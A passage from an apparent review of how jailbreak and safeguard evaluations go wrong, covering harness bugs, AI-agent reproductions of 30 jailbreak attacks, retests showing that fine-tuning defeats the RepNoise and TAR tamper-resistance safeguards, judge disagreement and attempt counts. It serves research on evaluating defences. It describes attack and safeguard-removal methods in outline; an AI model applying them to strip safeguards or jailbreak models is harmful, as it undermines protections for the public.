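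Another fix made Inspect shuffle a dataset when the user sets the shuffle seed to 0. Before the fix, Inspect presumably skipped the shuffle, because Python treats 0 as false. The order makes no difference if a researcher runs every request, but one who saved money by running only the first 50 requests from a list sorted by topic would have tested one or two kinds of harm while believing the sample was random.

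Two of Inspect's built-in scoring functions could also grade with the wrong model when a user evaluated one task on several models without specifying a grader. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made benchmarks for the framework, had a related fault in its version of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark that uses a language model to rate each answer for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. According to the change log in Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, earlier versions could select a grader other than Inspect's designated one when the user hadn't named one, and a fix on 12 February 2026 made the program use the designated grader.

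JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, addresses a related problem. It contains 13 judges from earlier papers and warns users whose setup differs from the original. In Beyer's (2025) example, a user runs a judge on GPT-4o, and the package warns that the original paper used an older GPT-3.5 model. The user's setting does take effect here, and choosing a newer judge can be legitimate, but the warning at least ensures that the change is deliberate.

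Other fixes change which cases count toward the total. Earlier versions of Inspect recorded certain refusals by xAI's Grok models, and certain blocks under OpenAI's policy on biological risks, as failed test cases. Inspect now records them as answers stopped by a content filter. Suppose a test has 100 requests, with 20 successful jailbreaks, 50 ordinary refusals and 30 blocks. The correct ASR is 20%. A researcher who excludes the 30 blocks as failed cases gets 20 out of 70, or 29%, so the blocks make the model look weaker.

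None of these entries reports scores from before and after the fix. The closest is an entry about Inspect, which used to move the text of some prompts after their images. The developers warn that restoring the original order may shift baseline results for such tests, but they don't estimate by how much. A software team has little reason to rerun other people's experiments after every repair, particularly when doing so costs money. As a result, although the log explains how most of the faults worked, their effect on scores is unknown.

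### Corrections with scores attached

EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* give scores before and after two repairs to lm-evaluation-harness. Orca 2's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, rose from 0% to 42%. A score on the English part of MGSM, a test of school mathematics, rose from 0% to 50%. The old code had failed to find the final answer in the model's text, so it marked every answer wrong. The BIG-Bench Hard repair also changed the prompts, so some of the 42-point gain may have come from the model giving better answers rather than from the code finding them more reliably.

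Both are tests of ability, and their results can't be converted into an effect on ASR. But the same fault would be easier to miss in a jailbreak test. People check the code when a capable model scores 0% on school mathematics problems, because that score is implausible. An ASR close to 0% is plausible, since some well-defended models have one.

Earlier notes on the same page describe a bug in version 0.4.0 that sometimes cut answers off too early because the program mishandled the strings that mark where an answer should stop. The developers fixed it in the next version without publishing scores. In a jailbreak test, the bug would tend to raise ASR under a phrase-matching judge, as a short answer limit does, but could lower it under a judge that looks for harmful detail. The developers were still planning support for chat templates and system prompts on locally run models, so anyone who tested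 a chat model with those versions had to add the formatting themselves or do without it.

Published results can also change because they were incomplete. The first public set of HarmBench results, *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), came with a note that a small fraction of the test cases had not finished generating because of problems with certain models. The team planned to add them later. Nothing in the note suggests that the scoring was wrong, but two people who downloaded the results at different times could correctly compute different success rates for the same model.

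This makes version numbers important. UK AISI put out 24 releases of Inspect AI between 16 September and 31 October 2026. If a paper names the framework but not the release, readers cannot tell which of the faults above were still in the code when the experiment ran.

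## Attempts to reproduce published jailbreak and safeguard results

Researchers can check a published result by rerunning the original code or by writing new code from the paper's description. A rerun repeats any bug in the original, as Carlini's rerun of DeepSec's FGSM code did. New code can avoid the old bugs but may add its own, and if its result differs from the published one, researchers still have to work out why.

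### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new code for 30 jailbreak attacks from 26 papers. Official code was available for 22 of the attacks, and for the other eight the agents had only the paper. None of the attacks uses the target model's gradients, and all send ordinary text, so the token-filter errors that affect GCG could not arise.

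Three agents, each running on a different language model, divided the work:

- The planner read the paper, its appendices and any official code, then wrote a specification listing the attack's steps, prompts and default settings.
- The coder turned the specification into a program and ran it until it worked without errors on at least one request.
- The auditor compared the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sent it back if anything was missing or different. The number of rounds was limited.

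The process took 28 minutes per attack on average. Fang and colleagues then tested each attack under the conditions of one experiment in its paper, with the same target model and requests and, where possible, the same judge. In three cases, GPT-4o replaced the original human judges.

The gap for each attack is the rebuilt version's attack success rate minus the published rate. Fang and colleagues present the mean gap of +0.26 percentage points as evidence of high fidelity. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute value of 5.7 points.

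### Why the mean gap is so small

Large gaps in opposite directions cancel when averaged. The SATA-MLM attack scored 20 points above its published rate and the ISA attack scored 16 points below, but their average gap is only +2. The mean size of the gaps, ignoring direction, is more informative. The results are still fairly good by that measure, and 24 of the 30 attacks scored within 10 points of their published rates. Some of the remaining difference is probably chance, since a rate measured on 50 requests has a standard error of 5.7 points when the true rate is 80%.

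The attacks with official code scored 2.0 points too high on average, and those without it scored 4.5 points too low. A different mix of the two groups would have moved the overall mean error away from zero.

A repair step also pushed the mean upward. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and patched the code. The patched version replaced the old one unless it scored lower. An attack that scored 20 points above its published rate got no such check.

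Six attacks went through the repair step, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This 8.6-point improvement in a fifth of the attacks raised the overall mean by 1.7 points, from about −1.5. The rule keeps the better of two noisy scores, so it would tend to raise the mean even if the patches did nothing.

Fang and colleagues conclude that most of the shortfall in these six attacks came from faults in the rebuilt code rather than gaps in the papers. If so, anyone who tested a model with the unrepaired versions would have overestimated its robustness. ISA was the only attack that did not improve. Its logic already matched the official code, and the repair agent suggested in its notes that the cause lies in message formatting, the default answer length or the way the program assembles its prompts, but nobody tested these explanations.

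A score higher than the published one can also indicate a poor reproduction. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's 20-point gain partly to stronger retries, which left fewer invalid or refused attempts. A program that retries more effectively than the original runs a stronger attack, so its score doesn't confirm the published result.

For three attacks in the published table, the printed gap differs slightly from the difference between the two rates beside it. The mean of +0.26 follows from the rates, but the figure of 5.7 follows from the printed gaps; the rates give 5.9. Correcting these errors doesn't affect any conclusion.

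### How much the audit can catch

Two different programs can produce the same success rate, especially near 100%, so a matching rate doesn't prove that the rebuilt code is faithful. The auditor was supposed to provide separate evidence, but it mainly checked the code against the planner's specification. Its instructions forbid it to read the paper or to report code that matches the specification but differs from the paper, although another line inconsistently also requires an audit against the paper. If the planner misreads the paper, the coder can reproduce the mistake exactly and the auditor can approve it.

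Results with a weaker planner fit this concern. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner model with Kimi K2.5 and left the coder and auditor unchanged, the success rate of an attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. They ran each combination once, so small differences mean little, but a 54-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor evidently did not make up for the weaker plan.

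Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt attacks with the official code by hand, using eight criteria worth two points each. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16. The rebuilt ReNeLLM passed with 13, even though its success rate was 13.5 percentage points above the published one. It used a fixed temperature, whereas the original picked a new one for each call, but the comparison doesn't show whether this caused the gap.

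Under the coder's instructions, if a call to a language model still fails after several retries, the program records no answer and leaves the request out of the ASR. Leaving these requests out can raise the ASR, as in the earlier example of blocked requests, even though the rule's stated purpose is to keep failed attacks from inflating it.

### What official code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the official code to measure how much it helped. Using the code raised the attacks' mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The code included details that the papers left out, such as default settings, longer role descriptions and strict answer formats.

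These figures show that using the code made the attacks stronger, but they don't show that it made them more faithful. The published mean was 77.0%. The versions built from the papers alone averaged 10.5 points below that, and those built with the code averaged 9.3 points above it. In the table below, the paper-only rates are calculated by subtracting each attack's reported gain from its rate with the code.

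| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from paper only | Rebuilt with official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |

For four of the five attacks, the version built without the code came closer to the published rate. The exception is GTA, where using the code made up a shortfall of nearly 49 points. The five are not a representative sample, because Fang and colleagues chose some of them for having rebuilt rates that exceeded the published ones by the most.

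Using official code as a reference also makes the reproduction less independent. In the agents' instructions, the official code is the "gold standard" for details the paper leaves unclear, so an agent can treat a bug in that code as part of the method. The AdvTok code described earlier, for example, failed to open the assistant's turn. An agent that copied this omission might have matched the faulty rate of 56.5% on OLMo 2 and counted the reproduction as a success, while one that formatted the conversation correctly would have appeared to fall short.

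Jailbreak Foundry's design reduces this risk for some kinds of bug. A shared library handles message formatting, model calls and logging, and the evaluation program handles judging, so bugs in those parts of the original code are less likely to carry over. But a bug in the shared library could affect all 30 attacks.

The eight attacks rebuilt without official code are the better test for inherited bugs, because the agents had no code to copy. Their gaps averaged 5.2 points in absolute value, and the largest was −11.8 points. This is modest evidence that large bugs did not distort the published results for those eight attacks. The evidence is limited because two attacks went through the repair step, which used the published rate as its target, and because mistakes the judge made in both tests would not show up as a gap.

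### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choice. A few steps of fine-tuning can be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested two of these safeguards and found that small changes to the evaluation could reverse the results.

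The first safeguard, RepNoise, comes from Domenic Rosati and colleagues. It trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its evaluation uses a classifier that scores the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method that simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model to make them fail. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

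The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested is meant to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons. Its evaluation uses WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for such knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and Llama 3 8B without the safeguard scores 71%. A high score after an attack means the safeguard has failed.

### Random seeds and data order

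The RepNoise code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so the evaluation had no randomness. Qi and colleagues reran it unchanged and reproduced the published results. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the same model without RepNoise. The published figures were within the range of the five runs.

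The original TAR paper reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. In new runs over five seeds, each attack reached more than 60% at least once. As with RepNoise, the published figures were within the range of the new runs.

The best of five runs would be an unfair summary of most experiments, but it suits a security test, because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the most successful model. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is:

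1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a Hugging Face function could silently replace the random order with a sequential one, or replace the user's seed with a default.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the seed problem in the final version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They had originally tested TAR only on data orders that had also been used to train it. After they fixed the bug, the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the seed, as Qi and colleagues had reported.

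They still defended a narrower claim, and the abstract now refers to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands. In nearly all their attacks, the safeguard held for the first 500 steps whatever the data order. This is compatible with the findings of Qi and colleagues, who ran 1,000 steps, but an attacker could also run more than 500.

### The training routine

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face instead of each team's own. The attacks became more consistent and usually more successful, and the model protected by RepNoise was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

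The new evaluation of RepNoise used a different training program and also sampled the model's answers at a temperature of 0.9, while the original always took the most likely token. The sampling difference is in the appendix, but the main text lists the training program as the only difference. The two programs also calculated the loss differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

The difference in the loss came from a bug in the RepNoise code. Fine-tuning should teach the model to produce the harmful answers, but the code also calculated the loss on the questions and the padding tokens. In an example with 100 real tokens and 300 padding tokens, three-quarters of the loss would come from predicting padding if every token counted equally. This would probably weaken the attack and make the safeguard look better, but Qi and colleagues did not measure the bug's effect separately.

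They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. This overlap could bias the result in either direction, because both the defence and the attack were trained on test questions. They then assembled new attack and test sets with no overlap and again found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected models, so the overlap alone can't explain why the safeguard failed in their tests.

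The attack's learning rate schedule affected whether the TAR safeguard appeared to work, although neither of the two schedules is a bug. In one of the original attacks, the learning rate rose gradually at the start and then stayed constant, and the results varied widely between seeds. When the learning rate instead rose over a longer period and then declined, the attack restored most of the lost accuracy every time.

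Qi and colleagues attribute this to how TAR responds to fine-tuning. In the attacks it resists, the first few steps produce extremely large gradients, which probably damage the model before it can relearn anything. A gentler start avoids the damage. TAR therefore seems to partly resemble gradient masking, since it disrupts the attacker's optimisation but leaves the knowledge in the model.

In another experiment, fine-tuning on text covering knowledge that TAR was designed to preserve also restored much of the accuracy on WMDP-Bio. This supports the explanation, because that text should not have taught the model the suppressed material. Tamirisa and colleagues report a seemingly conflicting result: fine-tuning on economics texts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Both results could be right, because the economics test used a different dataset and a learning rate one-tenth as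 high.

### The prompt format

Some of the suppressed knowledge was accessible without fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a question as plain text and compares the scores it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. Qi and colleagues varied this by adding either Llama 3's chat template or a token that marks the beginning of the text, or both. The table gives the accuracy of the unprotected model and of two releases of TAR on WMDP-Bio.

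| Prompt format | No safeguard | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Beginning token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

A single extra token raised the first release's score from chance level to nearly 40%. The format also affected the unprotected model's score, so the safeguard's apparent benefit ranged from 47 points with plain text to 15 with both additions.

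With the chat template, the models usually replied in sentences instead of starting with an answer letter, so a test that checks only the first token can score them too low. When people or GPT-4o graded the full replies, the first release scored more than 45%.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data, where the examples meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities included a significant amount of the material it was supposed to forget. They removed that material and retrained the model with the same method. Qi and colleagues tested this second release and confirmed that its accuracy no longer jumped when the format changed.

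But the repair damaged the model's general abilities. When Qi and colleagues asked the second release harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", it often produced gibberish. Its scores on ordinary tests also depended heavily on whether the prompt included the beginning token. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 24.9% without the token and 0.2% with it, while the original Llama model scored about 55% either way. Someone who checked only the WMDP-Bio score would have missed this damage, and testing general ability in only one format could have led them to seriously misjudge its extent.

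### Average and worst-case attacks

The final TAR paper tests the biology safeguard against 26 fine-tuning attacks, each repeated with three seeds. The protected model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio averages 35.2% after an attack, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model. But four of the attacks raise it to 60% or more, and the strongest raises it to 68%.

Both the average and the maximum are correct summaries of the same tests. The average depends on which attacks the researchers include and how many variants of each they run. Qi and colleagues point out that the 2024 version tested 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. The two LoRA attacks largely defeated the safeguard, but the other 26 outweighed them in the average. An attacker who knows which attack works best can use that one, so the maximum is the better guide to how much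 protection the safeguard provides.

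## The same attack under different evaluation settings

An attack's success rate can also change greatly when the code does exactly what its authors intended. Researchers have to choose a judge, a number of attempts and a way of generating answers, and careful people choose differently. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices by running eight attacks on three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways:

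- a keyword rule, the early kind of judge that looks only for refusal phrases
- a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model that followed StrongREJECT's written scoring instructions

### Three judges and three rankings

The table gives each attack's success rate over 150 cases, 50 for each model.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
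|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR, in which a second model revises the request | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, which uses nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search for prompts | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
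| Examples of compliance before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help. The keyword rule ran correctly, so the 96.0% is not the result of a bug, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much harmful help the attack produced.

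No judge is always the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. Even the keyword rule can be too strict, because a harmful answer may include an apology. It counted 46 successes for persuasion on Vicuna, while Qwen3-30B counted 50.

The study is small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not systematically check Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was judging attacks it had helped create, which may have contributed to persuasion ranking first. These limitations don't come close to explaining the 93-point gap on translation, but they are a reason not to treat the last column as ground truth.

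### One line of scoring code

StrongREJECT's instructions ask the judge whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so, otherwise 0) and for ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The published method combines them as:

score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

The two ratings add up to between 2 and 10, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. An answer with two ratings of 3 gets (3 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and fails. Suppose a programmer instead divides each rating by five and takes the average, which also looks like a sensible way to keep the score from exceeding 1. The same answer then gets (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 and passes, as does every other answer whose ratings add up to 6. With no rescaling, every answer that isn't a refusal passes, because the average of two ratings is at least 1.

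The study itself may have this problem. An earlier thesis on the experiments gives the formula without the rescaling step, and Nguyen and colleagues write that the scoring code still needs checking. However, their published averages suggest that the code did rescale the scores. All 27 averages are multiples of 0.0025, as expected for averages of 50 scores in steps of one-eighth, and several could not come from scores in steps of one-tenth.

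The entry for translation on Vicuna still doesn't fit. The study reports three successes and an average score of 0.035, which means that the 50 scores add up to 1.75. Three scores above 0.5 would add up to at least 1.875. The figures would agree if the program had counted a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, as in the worked example. Counting it that way can change only a few verdicts for translation, but it may change more for the other attacks.

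### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each must be an accurate estimate, which they call measurement validity. Judge errors threaten the second condition. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is:

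expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

In one example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. On the first model, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks (its TPR) and 16% of failed ones (its FPR) as successful, so the expected attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. On the second model, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its answers. Readers can't detect this if a paper reports only the judge's overall accuracy.

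Judges can differ enough to change a conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the same attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking of the two models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% between models.

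*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results for judges, with four of them doing only slightly better than chance on average. However, the people labelling the answers saw only those that a fifth judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges would do much better on everything a model writes. Still, an ASR counts the answers that some judge marked as harmful, so the difficult sample is the one that matters for published rates.

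### Answer length and the MMLU dispute

Researchers had run into both problems before the current round of papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. For HarmBench, they fixed answer length at 512 tokens because it had a large effect on ASR, and they replaced phrase matching as the main scoring method.

Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the length result to the judge rather than to length itself, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless. This seems right for judges that match phrases. Using a fixed answer length makes results comparable across papers, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts correct. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish its answer, since that is what a user sees.

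A 2023 dispute over MMLU, a capability test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, showed how easily people mistake a difference in settings for a bug. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public model ranking, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running three programs on the same questions: the code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used.

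The prompts differed only slightly, for instance in whether the word "Choices" came before the options. The scoring differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM let the model produce its most likely next token, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit.
- The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

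| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored highest under the first two programs and Falcon 40B under the third. A conversion factor could not have corrected the ranking, because the harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA perfectly and scored it with the harness would have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

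Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, and the leaderboard's maintainers reran its models. This resolved the discrepancy only on that leaderboard, which Hugging Face has since archived. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still criticized model developers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts.

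### How the number of attempts changes the score

Most jailbreak papers count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. The formula given earlier for repeated fine-tuning attacks then applies, with K independent attempts that each have a chance p of success:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 90 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore have a reported ASR of 60% without anyone having made a mistake.

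In a second experiment on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts each was allowed. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five answers per request and limited rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

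The choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain either gap, since a rate of 32% on that many requests has a margin of error of about 13 points. But the experiment cut rewriting's starting points from five to one as well as removing most of its attempts, and each revision depends on the one before, so the number of attempts may not account for the whole drop. The second comparison also doesn't equalise compute, because rewriting makes additional model calls to rephrase and check its prompts.

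The formula can't predict the new rates from the old ones either. If p were 0.32 for every request, DeepInception would succeed on 85% of requests with five answers each, but the new rate is 66%. Some requests are harder than others, and extra attempts add little when a request almost always fails or succeeded the first time.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of the number of attempts. It gives 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and records the success rate after each call. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, it compares TAP, which uses a second model to search through a tree of rewordings, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and tries again. After five calls, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, so an author could make either attack look stronger by choosing the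 number of calls.

The reversal doesn't hold on GPT-4o, where TAP was still well ahead after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also differ in total computation. ReNeLLM, the most successful of the attacks that use a helper model, needed only 3.9 target calls per request on average, but He and colleagues found that it made many calls to its helper before each one. They counted target calls because a tester can observe them directly and because companies limit them. Someone running an attack on a private copy of a model might care more about total computation.

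Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge marks 1% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent, the same formula gives at least one false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if the attack never works. Giving each attack the same number of attempts removes an unfair advantage, but the reported success rates are still inflated.

### One answer against 392

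Well-known papers have compared attacks that were given unequal numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings used to generate answers, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% comes from generating 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and having a scoring model choose the best one, while the 31% comes from a single answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

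Both numbers may be correct, and the paper described how it got them. But comparing them fails the test of conceptual coherence, because one measures how often an answer is harmful and the other measures how often the worst of 392 answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

They also reran part of the experiment, generating 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, because raising the temperature spread the successes over more requests. Suppose that two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. Both rates are then 20%. If instead all ten succeed a fifth of the time, the single-answer rate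 is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

### Asking again without an attack

If repetition alone can raise a success rate, a fair test of an attack needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. In the main experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests once, in its original wording, and the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. In the repeated-sampling experiment mentioned earlier, with 100 answers to each request at the software's default temperature, the success rate was 100% according to the keyword rule, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B.

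Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible. The judge's errors could produce the same pattern, since a false positive rate of 0.7% would give an apparent success rate of about 50% after 100 independent attempts. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the true rate at roughly 42%. This supports their interpretation, but they describe the reading as informal and subjective.

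Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. That comparison allowed the attacks about 50 attempts but gave the unmodified requests only one, and Llama 2 7B answered 31% of these. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best attack in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, and a temperature of 2.0 produces a lot of odd text that a judge may misread, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the 17 attacks had not been shown to work better than repeating the unmodified request.

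Some of the same requests are harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that properly answers them gets a higher ASR, which raises another doubt about the baseline. Of the ten requests in the category for political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was fine in two.

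### Which configuration to report

An attack usually has its own settings, and authors tend to publish the result from the best configuration. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose also reporting the average over all tested configurations and the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded, which they call union coverage. They tested PAIR with three instruction templates and up to three rounds of revision, and an encoding attack called bijection learning in 36 configurations. They ran both attacks on Mistral 7B with 100 HarmBench requests.

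| Attack | Best configuration | Average | At least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (9 configurations) | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning (36 configurations) | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

The gap between the first two columns, calculated as (best − average)/best, is 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. The best result is therefore a much poorer guide to usual performance for bijection learning than for PAIR.

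Averaging across configurations is open to the same objection as averaging the attacks on TAR, because an attacker can pick the best one. Maple and colleagues agree that the best configuration's success rate is worth reporting, but argue that even this rate can understate the danger, because different configurations succeed on different requests.

Union coverage, however, combines the effect of varying the configuration with the effect of making more attempts, since trying nine configurations takes at least nine attempts. With one round of revision, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests and together covered 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%. The templates may each suit different requests, as Maple and colleagues believe, but chance could also produce this result. Running the best template three times would help separate the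 two explanations, but Maple and colleagues report no such test.

Some settings belong to the target model rather than the attack. In the GCG experiments on Llama 3.1 8B described at the start, Beyer and colleagues found that removing the system message lowered ASR from 77% to 47%. Storing the model's weights with 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, lowered it from 77% to 71%.

### Variation between runs

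Even with every setting fixed, a second run may give a different result. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label between runs. At a temperature of 0, between 5% and 12% still changed label with the seed.

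Part of that remainder comes from inconsistent verdicts by the judge, and a move from refusal to partial help counts as a change, so the figures overstate how often a model switches between safe and unsafe. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall rate. The results also depend on the mix of requests. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

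Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers on commercial services either. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Monteuuis and colleagues also varied the judge's temperature. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, ASR fell by 12 to 24 points. A judge that calls a borderline answer harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row in only 35% of cases. With the judge's temperature at 0, the extra verdicts made no difference. The direction of the effect seems clear, but its size is doubtful. In the paper's summary, a higher judge temperature inflates ASR by up to 54 points, while in the results, ASR falls by 54 points under the ten-verdict rule. The test set has ten requests in one passage and 1,000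 in another, although it is supposed to be a subset of JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests. The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, so the researchers think rankings are safer than absolute rates.

The reliability of a single run depends on the experiment. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran a GCG test with 100 prompts five times on each of six models and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. With that much variation, a five-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Searches that build on their own earlier steps can vary far more. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated search for weaknesses in an AI agent produced between 0 and 16 findings, depending on the random seed.

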